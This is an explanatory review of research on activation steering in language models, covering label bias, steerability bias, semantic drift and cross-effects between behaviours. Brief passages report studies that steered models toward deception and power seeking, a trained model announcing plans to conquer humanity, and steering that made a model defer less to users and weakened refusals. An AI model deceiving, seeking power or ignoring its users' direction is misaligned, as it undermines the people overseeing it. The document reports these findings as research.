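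The exact match between the last two columns is weaker evidence than it looks. Any two methods that force the same label on every question will score the same, however they work inside the model. Yuan and Vlachos also compared outputs when drawing tokens at random, and agreement stayed very high, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.94. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.)

A constant bonus explains Qwen's results on the same tests less well. Qwen's scores before and after steering also add up to 100% on each test, and the counts show that steering made every right answer wrong and every wrong answer right. But a bonus for "entailment" can't change answers that were already "entailment", and Qwen's unsteered answers on ProntoQA were a mixture of labels. Yuan and Vlachos don't comment on this.

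Steering only part of the answer is a better test of whether the vector changed the reasoning. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and then a label. Steering only at the final label gave the full 100% recovery on the failing rules, while steering only the reasoning tokens gave none. If the vector had improved the reasoning, steering the reasoning tokens should have changed at least some of the labels, since the reasoning is part of the model's input when it generates the label.

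Yuan and Vlachos report that models steered throughout gave the label without reasoning first, but also that steering left the reasoning before the label unaltered. These two findings can't both be true of the same outputs. Either way, the labels didn't come from better reasoning.

Yuan and Vlachos report that random vectors of the same length as the steering vector, and vectors at right angles to it, left the outputs unchanged, but they give no figures. Random vectors did change some answers in the quiz experiment, so direction seems to matter more for the label vector, although the relative strength of the steering may have differed between the two experiments.

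In a further control, Yuan and Vlachos shuffled which examples counted as successes and which as failures, and the resulting vector still scored 100% on contradiction questions. They say that labels and outcomes coincide so closely in this model that even shuffled groups differ along the label direction. But a random shuffle should mostly cancel that difference, leaving a small remainder that is as likely to point towards "entailment" as towards "contradiction". Scaling the vector to length one then makes this remainder as long as the real vector. The result may therefore have depended on the particular shuffle, which repeating the control with many shuffles would test.

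Two more controls are consistent with the vector being a label direction that acts close to the output. Steering at layer 2 raised accuracy only from 63.4% to 78.9%, and it made 3,465 right answers wrong. Yuan and Vlachos also translated Llama's vector into Qwen's activation space, using a linear map fitted to 1,000 pairs of activations. The translated vector raised Qwen's accuracy from 6.2% to 96.6%, while a random map had no effect. The two models probably share a direction for the word "contradiction", since a vector from a one-billion-parameter model that never detects contradictions is unlikely to have improved Qwen's logic.

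### The strength table contradicts the text

Yuan and Vlachos tried several steering strengths on Llama, with the vector always on. These are the accuracies in their table.

| α | Original questions | CLUTRR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.6% | 50% |
| 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 and 2.0 | 68.3% | 50% |

According to the paper's text, strengths up to 0.5 are too weak to help, and strengths from 1.0 upwards override the model's answers everywhere. The paper concludes that no strength restores the contradictions without ruining the entailments. But in the table, even α = 0.25 gives a perfect score.

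The appendix describes the 100% figures as results on contradiction questions alone. That could explain them, since a model that always answers "contradiction" would get all of those questions right. But the unsteered model gets none of them right, and the first row gives 69.6%, its accuracy on the full mixture. The columns would therefore have to switch from one set of questions to another partway down the table. Even if they do, a strength of 0.25 was not too weak.

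If every row covers the full mixture, a range of strengths gives perfect answers, and the claim that no strength works is false. The toy model at α = 0.75 shows how a constant bonus could produce this result. Llama's logits would then already separate true hypotheses from false ones and need only a small shift, which would be a more interesting finding than what Yuan and Vlachos report. It would also make 1.5 an odd strength to select.

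The bottom row also has problems. If all the contradictions were right at α = 1.5, an overall accuracy of 68.3% means that 54.5% of the entailment answers stayed correct. In the transfer test, 40.4% did. According to the appendix, steering flipped all of them, which would put overall accuracy at 30.3%. Accuracy also shouldn't be the same at 1.5 and 2.0, since a larger bonus should flip more answers.

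None of this undermines the transfer result at α = 1.5, because that result comes from a separate count of the 500 answers and held across several variations. Nor does it undermine the finding that steering the label token alone is enough. Together, these results are good reason not to treat the 100% score on the failing rules as better logic. It is unclear whether weaker steering would have helped, but publishing the accuracy for each label at each steering strength would answer that.

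### When the gain comes from formatting

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model, improved the most. Steering raised its accuracy from 0 to 100% on CLUTRR and SpartQA, and from 6% to 94% on ProntoQA. Before steering, the scoring program could read almost none of the model's answers, because it searched for a label in a structured format and the model wrote long repetitive passages or unrelated text instead. The steering vector made the model write a label in that format.

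Yuan and Vlachos checked whether the unreadable text contained correct answers by searching for either label anywhere in the output. On CLUTRR this raised the unsteered score only to 12%. But the search could have missed correct answers. The CLUTRR prompt they print calls for a family relationship and contains neither label, so a correct reply such as "aunt" would still score zero. They also stopped every output at 512 tokens, and a model trained to reason at length may not have reached an answer by then.

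They conclude that the vector forced a label that happened to match the correct one. But a single forced label can't explain the CLUTRR result. Half of those questions need "entailment" and half need "contradiction", so one label would score 50%, and the steered answers included both. To get all 100 right, something must have picked the correct label for each question. Perhaps DeepSeek could already solve the problems and steering got it to state the answers in a readable form, or perhaps there was an error in the scoring. Printed outputs would help to decide between these explanations. Either way, the starting score of zero measured formatting, so the rise to 100% can't measure improved logic.

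Steering vectors trained to raise mathematics scores can also encode the answer format. *Label-free steering* (2026) trained one on problems about images, with the final answer in a box. The token closest to this vector was the digit 0, followed by other digits, multiple-choice letters and the backslash that begins the box command. Vectors trained without the box favoured connecting words instead. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) used a fixed bonus for each token instead of a steering vector. Accuracy still rose slightly, because the bonuses favoured the layout and opening phrases of correct solutions and discouraged drifting off the task. Such gains are real and can be useful, even if the model is no better at mathematics.

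### A checklist for claims about better reasoning

Yuan and Vlachos recommend five checks before anyone credits a steering vector with improving a model's reasoning:

- Apply the vector to related tasks on which the model already scores at least 95%.
- Report the side effects with the vector always on, as well as with it restricted to the failing tasks.
- Compare how often each label appears before and after steering.
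- Compare the vector with a plain logit bonus.
- Where the weights are available, measure the angle between the vector and the stored vectors of the labels.

Counting labels is the easiest of these checks and would have exposed the answer bias in the Llama result immediately. It needs only the model's answers, so outsiders could apply it to a model whose weights are secret. Yuan and Vlachos didn't carry out the last check.

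They also suggest ways to build a cleaner vector, such as balancing the labels in both groups of examples or removing the part of the vector that lies along the label direction. They don't report testing either method.

### Balanced labels don't remove the bias

An older experiment suggests that balancing may not be enough. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) steered two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, on 40 sets of two-option questions, mostly about the model's attitudes and personality. They used Panickssery and colleagues' method and randomised which letter stood for the wanted answer.

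For each question, they subtracted the other option's logit from the wanted option's logit at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They fitted a line to these differences and called its slope the steerability. The vector works as intended when the slope is positive and has the opposite effect when it is negative.

Despite the balancing, the average slope often depended heavily on whether the wanted answer was A or B. The model was easier to steer when the wanted answer was B on questions about accepting a change to a neutral goal, but when it was A on a set about self-awareness. On the many questions with "Yes" and "No" as options, steering generally worked better towards "Yes".

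Tan and colleagues call this steerability bias. It changes how fast the logits move as steering strength increases, so a correction made without steering doesn't remove it. An ordinary preference for one letter affects the logits before steering, and an experimenter can correct it by subtracting a constant.

Suppose that one unit of steering adds 1 point to the wanted option because of its content and 2 points to option B because of its letter. The slope, or the change in the wanted option's lead per unit of steering, is then 3 when the wanted answer is B and 1 − 2 = −1 when it is A. If each letter is the wanted answer equally often, the average slope is 1, so the vector seems to work even though it favors the wrong answer on half the questions. Tan and colleagues found sets in which almost half the questions had negative slopes. The letter and the choice between "Yes" and "No" explained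 much of the variation in slope in some sets, but most of it remained unexplained in others.

Tan and colleagues do not establish why the bias persists when the data is balanced. Balancing should cancel the average difference between A and B in the vector, but later layers might still respond differently to the same vector depending on which letter goes with the wanted answer.

In a follow-up, Braun tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 of these question sets, and about a third of the answers moved the wrong way. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across sets. Braun argues that the letter effect is one case of a broader problem, in which individual pairs of examples often point in different directions, so their average represents many of them poorly.

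The lengths of the vectors support this. In the sets that were easiest to steer, the differences between paired activations were typically about twice as long as the average of those differences. In the hardest sets they were more than four times as long, which can happen only if the individual differences largely cancel out when averaged. This is a correlation in a single model, as Braun points out, and doesn't prove that disagreement between the pairs causes the failures.

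Rewriting the training prompts didn't help much. *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared seven prompt styles, some with added instructions or worked examples. The resulting vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but they worked about equally well on average, and no style was clearly best.

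### Fewer stereotypes, or fewer irrelevant answers?

A social bias score can also improve for the wrong reason. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 machine learning workshop paper by Raedler, Li and colleagues, describes experiments that steered models away from stereotypes. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs, as intended, in models that had only been pretrained, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype.

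An invented example shows how an overall score can hide this. Suppose a model completes 100 sentences and gives 50 stereotypical endings, 30 that go against the stereotype and 20 that are irrelevant. A common kind of bias score ignores the irrelevant endings, so it starts at 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. If steering turns 15 of the irrelevant endings into ones that go against the stereotype, the score falls to 50 out of 95, or 52.6%, and the model looks less biased even though it still gives 50 stereotypical endings.

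Raedler and colleagues hypothesize that fine-tuning compresses activations into fewer directions, so that steering against one behaviour also affects unrelated ones. The overall score does not measure what they call intervention fidelity, the degree to which steering changes the behaviour it was meant to change. In the invented example, listing all three counts before and after steering would reveal the problem.

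## Semantic drift in rewriting and role-play

A steered model can write a fluent, polite sentence on the right subject that makes a different claim from the one the user asked for. This drift is harder to measure than a bias towards one label, which researchers can detect by counting labels.

Perplexity can miss such changes. Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, compared steered and unsteered answers from three models with eight or nine billion parameters, using 11 sets of questions. Steered answers were significantly more ambiguous in 94% of the combinations of model and question set, and more contradictory in 91%. They offered less evidence for their claims in 49% of combinations and more in 33%. None of the 15 features scored had a correlation with perplexity above 0.38. (A language model did the scoring, and on most features it agreed only moderately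 with a human reader.)

### Three forms of drift

Semantic drift takes at least three forms, and each needs a different kind of check.

A steered model can replace the requested question with one about something else, as when the quiz question about deserts became one about continents. Comparing the output with the request is enough to catch this error.

An altered claim stays on topic but changes what the text asserts. A reader can find one only by knowing the truth or comparing the text with a source.

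A rewrite can keep the main claim of the original but add or omit details. Omissions are the hardest to notice because nothing in the text looks wrong.

Summaries can be checked against their source for altered claims and stray facts. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered the sentiment of summaries with difference-of-means vectors. One source was a news article about the airline Finnair after the loss of flight MH17 over Ukraine. Without steering, a Llama model with one billion parameters wrote that Finnair had admitted flying over Ukraine after denying it. When steered towards positive sentiment at a strength of 1.5, the model reversed this claim, writing that Finnair admitted it *didn't* fly there, to the great relief of passengers. The steered summary also said Finnair expressed sympathy to Singapore Airlines, although MH17 was a Malaysia Airlines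 flight.

A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters dropped a smaller detail when summarising a chat. Its unsteered summary listed someone's homework as two exercises, some chapter reading and a vocabulary review. When steered towards negative sentiment, the model left out the vocabulary review and called the reading "repetitive".

Braun and colleagues suggest that the model invents details when the requested tone conflicts with the source, as in a cheerful summary of bad news. When people checked 25 summaries per setting, the one-billion-parameter model contradicted its source 4 times without steering, 10 times when steered toward negative sentiment and 9 times when steered toward positive sentiment. Steering for readability, which is mostly stylistic, led to 7 and 5 contradictions. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model went from 1 contradiction to 3 and 4 when steered for sentiment.

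The samples are so small that any one of these gaps could be due to chance, but they are all in the same direction. Automatic scores can also miss these contradictions. In the eight-billion-parameter model, measures of how closely a summary matches a reference stayed stable at sentiment strengths between −1.5 and 1.5, but the human check found extra contradictions at both −1.5 and 1.5.

### Forty-seven replies to stereotypes

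Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan (2026), in *IHLC at LT-EDI 2026*, describe their entry to a competition on gender-inclusive language. They used fine-tuning for one part, which asked for neutral rewrites such as "firefighter" for "fireman". They used steering for the other part, which asked for counter-narratives, which are empathetic, persuasive replies to statements such as "Women are not good at math".

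They steered Gemma-3-4B-it, a Google model with four billion parameters, at layer 16. To get the vector, they subtracted the activations of biased sentences from those of their inclusive versions, then took the main axis of variation among the differences. They combined steering with a prompt that asked for a rewrite, and labeled each of the 47 outputs by hand with one type of failure. Every output began "People of all gender identities", so the table omits those words.

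| Label | Outputs | Problem | Input | Rest of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 25 | Changes more of the sentence than necessary | Girls are bad at science | can excel in STEM fields |
| Entanglement | 11 | Swaps the trait for a related one | Girls are naive | possess innocence and vulnerability |
| Residual bias | 5 | Removes the gender but keeps the stereotype | Boys are careless | lack awareness and responsibility |
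| Over-steering | 4 | Abandons the sentence for general commentary | Women belong only in the kitchen | have diverse interests and deserve autonomy |
| Repetition and degeneration | 2 | Damages the text itself | Boys are reckless | can exhibitimpulsivenessandheedcaution |

The clearest example of an altered claim is the reply to "Boys are careless." A counter-narrative should dispute the link between boys and carelessness, for instance by pointing out that carelessness has little to do with gender. The steered model instead accused everyone of carelessness, in more formal words. A program that searched for gendered words would pass this reply because it no longer singles out boys, even though it never disagrees with the original sentence.

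Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan attribute the problem to the vector, which they computed from the last token of each sentence, so bias in the activations of earlier tokens could survive. They didn't test this, and the prompt suggests a simpler explanation. The model may have done the rewriting task well when the competition required the counter-narrative task. "People are careless" is a literal gender-neutral rewrite of "Boys are careless".

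The same confusion affects the labels. Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan mark down the science sentence because it replaces "science" with "STEM fields" and isn't a minimal edit, but it is a fine reply to someone who thinks girls are bad at science. They label the kitchen sentence as over-steering, yet it answers the stereotype more directly than anything else in the table. If the other outputs with these two labels are similar, up to 29 of the 47 "failures" would be acceptable counter-narratives.

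It is also hard to tell entanglement from residual bias. The rewrites of "Girls are naive" and "Boys are careless" both reworded the trait and applied it to everyone. Yet the annotator labeled the first entanglement and the second residual bias, perhaps because innocence sounds nicer than irresponsibility. All 47 outputs could also have been labeled faithfulness problems, since they share the same rigid opening, which Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan count as one. Because each output got only one label, the count of 25 shows how often the annotator chose faithfulness as the main problem, but is a poor guide to how often such problems occurred.

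Because every output was labelled as some kind of failure, the count can't give a failure rate either. The competition's judges, a language model with human checks, awarded 84.9% for politeness, 84.8% for fitting the context, and 64.7% for quality and relevance. This result was mediocre (sixth of seven entries), and relevance was probably the weak spot, but it doesn't amount to failure on all 47 outputs. The sample is also small, so the 53% faithfulness share has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points either way, and the two damaged outputs are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 14%.

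The biggest gap is that nobody reports what Gemma wrote with the same prompt and no vector, so the shared opening could come entirely from the prompt. Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan also recommend a steering strength α between 0.6 and 1.2 but don't give the value used for the 47 outputs. A principal axis normally has length one, so unless they rescaled it, α = 1 would move the activation by one unit. That is a tiny change if Gemma's activations are anything like the lengths of 75 to 391 measured in other models. They did see repetition loops at high α, so the vector had some effect at some settings. But the 47 outputs are better evidence of what drift looks like than of how often steering causes it.

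### Fifty behaviours and a judge

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025; revised in January 2026 as *What Can We Actually Steer?*), Bas and Novak compared steering with prompting, but not with an unsteered model. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 towards 50 behaviours in five categories, with 1,000 test prompts for each. Each vector was the difference between mean activations on prompts that encouraged a behaviour and on prompts that discouraged it or were neutral. For the comparison, they prompted Llama and a GPT-4 model to adopt the same behaviour.

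GPT-4.1 gave every answer three scores from 0 to 100, for how strongly it showed the trait, how coherent it was, and how relevant it was to the question. These are the average trait scores for four of the categories.

| Category | Examples | Steered Llama | Prompted Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion, neuroticism | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment behaviours | Deception, power seeking | 71.3 | 69.4 |
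| Persona archetypes | Pirate, vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie, Alan Turing | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The fifth category, style and format, gave mixed results. Steering could produce double spacing but did worse than a prompt at producing capital letters.

Relevance averaged 44.0 under steering, against 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. Coherence averaged 49.3, against about 88. Bas and Novak conclude that steered models often drift from the question and write about the steered behaviour instead.

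Some of the fall in relevance comes from the scoring. The relevance judge also penalised invented facts, and one of the 50 behaviours was hallucination, which steering raised by more than 60 points over prompting. Successfully steering towards hallucination therefore lowers the relevance score by design. The score mixes replaced questions with added facts, and the two cannot be separated afterwards.

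### Why Marie Curie is harder than extraversion

Bas and Novak explain the gap between categories by distinguishing dispositions from knowledge. Extraversion is a disposition that changes how a model talks about any topic, but playing Marie Curie requires knowing particular facts. They argue that adding a vector doesn't retrieve these facts when they aren't already in the context. Steering towards a doctor role failed in a similar way, scoring 40 to 60 points lower on the trait than prompting did.

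Averaging makes this plausible. The positive side of each vector is an average over 100 prompt-question pairs, made by combining 5 prompts with 20 questions. If radium matters for only one of the 20 questions, and so for 5 of the pairs, whatever the activations encode about radium enters the average at a twentieth of its strength. A feature common to all 100 pairs, such as speaking as a scientist in the first person, keeps its full strength. The vector would therefore encode Marie Curie's manner but very little about her life.

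Steering with a fixed vector also adds the same vector to the activations at every token, but a biography needs different facts at different points. If a prompt names Marie Curie, her name stays in the context, and the model can attend to it at later tokens to retrieve the fact each sentence needs.

No one has tested either explanation directly. The trait score is one number for overall resemblance, so it can't show whether the steered answers had wrong facts, no facts or just the wrong voice. Counting correct and incorrect biographical statements would distinguish these cases. The judge may also score some categories more strictly than others, since many different people are extraverted, but an imitation of Marie Curie has to match one specific person.

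The high personality score of 90.8 needs similar caution because part of it may reflect how the model behaves without steering. Chat models are already agreeable and conscientious, and Bas and Novak report no trait scores for unsteered Llama. This concern wouldn't apply to neuroticism, which few chat models display unprompted.

### Off the subject or unreadable?

Garbled answers are also irrelevant, so with coherence down to 49.3, some of the lost relevance must come from decoding corruption rather than semantic drift. The relevance of only the answers that stayed coherent would be a better measure of semantic drift, but Bas and Novak don't report it.

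In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a commercial tool that edits selected features inside a model. The coherence of an eight-billion-parameter Llama fell from 4.62 out of 5 with prompting to 2.24 with steering, and that of a 70-billion-parameter Llama fell from 4.94 to 3.89. But the judge was told to give the lowest grade to both random words and off-topic replies, so a readable essay on the wrong subject could score 1.

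Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* that a steered model's answers can become less relevant while staying readable. They steered Gemma 2 2B towards various concepts while it followed ordinary instructions. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 2 on the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The table shows changes from the unsteered model for English instructions.

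| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tailored to the concept | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 |
| Fixed prompt template | 0.765 | 0.304 | 0.019 |
| LoRA (light fine-tuning) | 1.078 | 0.304 | 0.028 |
| A-PSR (learned steering at all layers) | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.068 |
| Difference of means | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.260 |

A-PSR, which adjusts its strength at each token, reduced relevance seven times as much as fluency, and its answers were mostly readable but often irrelevant. Difference of means, the method used in most of the experiments described so far, reduced relevance and fluency about equally. It lost 0.84 points of relevance for each point of concept gained, compared with 0.37 for A-PSR. When the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, its relevance loss more than doubled, to 0.606.

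Answers also became less relevant with the fixed prompt and with fine-tuning. Some drift therefore comes from the task itself, since an answer about tax returns that must also bring in an unrelated concept has less space for tax returns. The results for the tailored prompt show that this drift can be small. A fair measure of the drift caused by steering would compare steered answers with those from an unsteered model and from another method that expresses the concept equally strongly.

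Steering doesn't always change the content of an answer. *MetaSteer* (2026) prints full answers to requests such as how to lose weight, steered in several directions. The wording, tone and layout changed, but the answers generally kept to the purpose of the instruction. These are selected examples with no count of failures, and keeping to the purpose is a loose standard, since a weight-loss guide can meet it and still gain a false claim about diet.

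### How much depends on the strength

Bas and Novak tested steering strengths from 1 to 20. Traits rose to a peak at low to moderate strengths and then faded. Relevance and coherence fell throughout, approaching zero at the highest strengths.

This makes the averages of 44.0 and 49.3 hard to interpret, because the paper describes them as covering all trials. If that includes the whole range of strengths, they mix usable settings with unusable ones. An average of 44 could also come from half the answers scoring 80 and half scoring 8. Testing a few more strengths at the top of the range would lower the average without showing anything new about steering at moderate strength.

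The ranking of behaviours may also depend on steering strength. In the paper's section on choosing a strength, persona archetypes and style cues reach the highest peaks, while personality traits and misalignment behaviours peak lower and fade sooner. In the main results, personality traits score highest and archetypes score poorly. Bas and Novak don't reconcile the two. Public figures have the lowest reported average in both, so that finding is the safest. Testing the broader rule that dispositions steer well and identities don't would require the scores for each category at each strength.

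Sprejer and colleagues tested only the tool's recommended strength, which is what a customer would get, but a weaker setting might have kept the text more coherent. Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength using a combined score for concept, relevance and fluency, so their table shows the losses that remain at settings chosen partly to limit them.

As Braun and colleagues raised the steering strength beyond 2, the models' summaries first included invented facts that suited the requested tone, and only began repeating words at higher strengths. Someone who raises the strength until the text looks broken, then lowers it slightly, could therefore settle on a value that produces fluent summaries with invented facts. Adding a prompt that asks for the same tone allows a lower strength. To shift sentiment by a given amount, Gemma 3 12B needed a strength of about 1.5 with steering alone and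 0.5 with the prompt added. But at some strengths, combining prompting and steering reduced quality more than steering alone, and the human check for contradictions didn't cover the combination.

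## Changes in behaviours that were not steered

Steering can also change behaviours that the experimenter wasn't considering. For example, a vector meant to make a model more thorough may make it admit uncertainty more often, and one meant to reduce bias may alter its moral judgements. A change in one behaviour caused by steering a different one is called a cross-effect.

Researchers usually check for cross-effects on only a few measures. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, checked more systematically in three open models, Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. They listed 67 behaviours, from asking clarifying questions to writing tests for code, and computed a difference-of-means vector for each. They kept the vectors that reliably changed their own behaviour, which left 52 for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen. Then they steered with each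 remaining vector and scored all 67 behaviours. The results form a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one.

### How to measure one entry

A behaviour can only change if it has a chance to appear, so the researchers wrote six sets of prompts and used 16 prompts from each. For example, "Book me a flight" invites a question, and an angry message about a crashing app invites empathy. They steered one middle layer at every token of the prompt and the answer.

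Each vector was first tested to find the widest range of strengths at which none of the sampled answers degenerated. An answer failed this check if its perplexity under the unsteered model rose by more than 20%, or if it repeated itself too much. The cross-effects therefore appear at strengths that leave the text readable, except for three vectors in the smallest model, which ran at 2.5 times their limit and account for about 3% of that model's total side effects. The check would not catch a fluent answer that had drifted from the question.

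The safe ranges differed greatly between models. Ong and colleagues scaled each vector to the average activation length, so their α is the relative strength η. The limits were between 0.008 and 0.06 in Gemma 3 4B but between 0.3 and 0.8 in Qwen. A relative strength that is harmless in one model can therefore do severe damage in another. Ong and colleagues compare effect sizes only within a model.

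Each vector was applied at five evenly spaced strengths within its range, and four answers were sampled per prompt at each strength. A larger model, Gemma 4 31B, then rated every answer from 1 to 4 on every behaviour. This produced about 128,000 answers and more than eight million ratings for each steered model.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the steered behaviour is initiative (making suggestions nobody asked for) and the measured one is giving examples. For one prompt, the average ratings are:

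| Strength | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating for examples | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.5 |

The best-fitting line through these points has a slope of 12, which means a rise of 12 × 0.04 = 0.48 points across the 0.04-wide range. Other prompts will give different slopes, some negative. The matrix entry is the average of the 96 slopes. If that average is 5, the rise across the range is 0.20 points.

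A *t*-test can check whether an average slope of 5 could be noise. If the slopes have a standard deviation of 15, the standard error is 15/√96 ≈ 1.53, and *t* = 5/1.53 ≈ 3.3. If the true average were zero, a *t* at least that far from zero would occur about 0.15% of the time.

There were 3,432 such tests for Gemma 3 4B, so at the usual 5% threshold about 170 would look significant even if steering had no side effects. Ong and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which tightens the threshold so that only about 5% of the reported effects should be false alarms. For this model the corrected threshold is about 1.6%, so the invented entry would pass. Entries that fail count as zero.

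### Common, but usually small

Between 33 and 50% of the pairs showed a significant effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points between the strongest steering against the behaviour and the strongest steering towards it, on a scale whose lowest and highest ratings are three points apart. The typical change from the unsteered model was about half as large.

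In the two larger models, more than a fifth of the significant effects were much bigger, exceeding half a point. These are some of the strongest in Gemma 3 4B.

| Steered behaviour | Measured behaviour | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the policy behind a restriction | Initiative | +1.09 |
| Going straight to steps that fix a problem | Giving examples | +1.04 |
| Giving minimal answers | Giving examples | −0.92 |
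| Adding security defences to code | Initiative | +0.92 |
| Using analogies | Simplicity for beginners | +0.89 |
| Explaining the policy behind a restriction | Punchy advertising copy | −0.89 |

The count of 22 to 33 side effects includes changes that a user would expect or even want. A minimal answer has little room for examples, and analogies are supposed to make things simpler for beginners. The behaviour of adding security defences is defined as adding them without being asked, which is already a kind of initiative.

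The effects are at least reproducible. Matrices built from two separate halves of the prompts ranked their entries similarly, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.86. Random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal strength. But this control covered only six of the matrix's thousands of entries and used one random seed. As with the quiz questions, vectors computed from real but unrelated contrasts would have been a harder test.

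The reliability of the ratings is a bigger concern. A second judge from the Qwen family ranked the answers almost identically, with a correlation of 0.93, but two language models can misread answers in the same way. For the human check, one of the researchers, who had not seen the judge's scores, corrected ratings drafted by a language model. Of the 15 behaviours checked, only four, including empathy, met the researchers' own standard for agreement between the corrected ratings and the judge's scores.

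### Longer answers with more in them

A single pattern, which Ong and colleagues call elaboration versus terseness, accounts for about 64% of the variance in the matrix. Initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching are at one end, and punchy copy and minimal answers are at the other.

When a matrix has a single pattern, each entry is roughly the product of two numbers, *a* for the steered behaviour and *b* for the measured one. Here *a* is how far a vector pushes answers towards elaboration, and *b* is how strongly a behaviour responds to that push. Suppose *a* is 2 for steering initiative and −1.5 for steering minimal answers, while *b* is 0.4 for giving examples and −0.3 for punchy copy. Through the change in elaboration alone, steering initiative then changes examples by +0.8 and punchiness by −0.6, and steering minimal answers changes them by −0.6 and +0.45.

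The pattern still explained 71 to 76% of the variance after removing the part of each rating that length predicted in unsteered text, so it isn't simply a result of the judge rating longer answers higher. Overlapping definitions can't account for it either, because the strongest pattern among the same 67 ratings explained only about 10% of the variance in unsteered answers. Length is still closely related to the pattern, since the vectors that shift answers most along it also lengthen them most (a correlation of about 0.93). The most likely explanation is that many vectors change how much a model writes, and that the extra text contains real examples, suggestions and explanations.

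This suggests that checking answer length is a simple precaution when steering a model. If a vector makes answers noticeably longer or shorter, a group of other behaviours has probably changed too. But a stable length doesn't rule out side effects. About half of the significant effects were due more to something other than the main pattern, and in the Gemma models these included most of the effects on safety-related behaviours.

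*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) also found a shared effect across vectors, this time in a model that could use tools such as web search and running code. Vectors for five traits all mainly made the model act more independently and defer less to the user. The vectors for persistence and risk calibration had effects of 0.52 and 0.40 standard deviations on their own traits, but 1.29 on autonomy. The shared effect may depend on the task, with length dominating in written answers and independence in work with tools.

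### When A raises B but B lowers A

Cross-effects between two behaviours are not always symmetric. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards uncertainty disclosure made its answers less thorough. One possible explanation is that a thorough answer includes its own weak points, while a model steered to express doubt hedges and stops early. Ong and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

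Such reversals are common. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26% had opposite signs (39, 95 and 53 pairs in the three models). When the researchers randomly split the prompts in half 200 times, both effects in a reversed pair kept their signs in both halves in at least 95% of cases on average.

These pairs defeat a common shortcut. To guess whether one vector will affect another behaviour, researchers often compute the cosine similarity between the two steering vectors:

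cos(v_A, v_B) = (v_A · v_B) / (‖v_A‖ ‖v_B‖)

The cosine similarity of two steering vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It is symmetric, so it gives the same prediction for how steering behaviour A affects behaviour B as for how steering B affects A. When the two effects have opposite signs, any symmetric measure predicts the wrong sign for one of them.

But asymmetry can't be the whole reason that cosine similarity fails. The researchers calculated that about 60 to 65% of the matrix's squared size is symmetric, and a good symmetric measure could in principle capture much of that. For behaviours left out of the fit, plain cosine similarity explained 19% of the variance in Qwen, 6% in Gemma 3 4B and 1% in Gemma 3 12B. The best of several refined versions reached 23%, but which version worked best depended on the model, and finding out required measuring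 the matrix first. Steering for an unrelated purpose can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, and low similarity to the refusal direction is no evidence that a vector is safe.

A training experiment shows more directly that two behaviours can be linked without their vectors overlapping. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model on documents about invented characters, each with two unrelated traits. One character loved owls and acacia trees, and another studied quantum mechanics and wanted to conquer humanity. Without steering, the trained model showed neither trait, but steering it towards a character's first trait also brought out the second. It named the acacia as its favourite tree in up to 60% of answers when steered towards owls, and announced plans for conquest in up to 90% when steered towards quantum mechanics.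 The same steering had no such effect on a model that hadn't been trained on the documents.

Hahm and colleagues then subtracted from each vector its component along the second habit's direction, which makes the cosine similarity zero. The second habit still appeared in up to 70% and 80% of answers for these two characters. These are the best figures from a search over layers and strengths, and they seem to rest on only ten test questions each, so the rise from 60% to 70% may be a single answer. Hahm and colleagues also created the links deliberately. Even so, the experiment shows that removing the overlap at the steered layer doesn't remove the side effect.

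### Forecasting side effects without steering

The later layers can explain why steering one behaviour changes another even when their vectors have a cosine similarity of zero, and why the effect depends on which behaviour is steered. Cosine similarity compares the vectors at the layer where steering happens, but several more layers process the change before it affects the text. In a toy model with two-number activations, let v_A = (1, 0) and v_B = (0, 1), so their cosine similarity is zero. Suppose the later layers turn v_A into (1, 0.5) and v_B into (−0.4, 1), where the first number now controls behaviour A and the second controls behaviour B. Steering A then raises B by 0.5, while steering B lowers A by 0.4.

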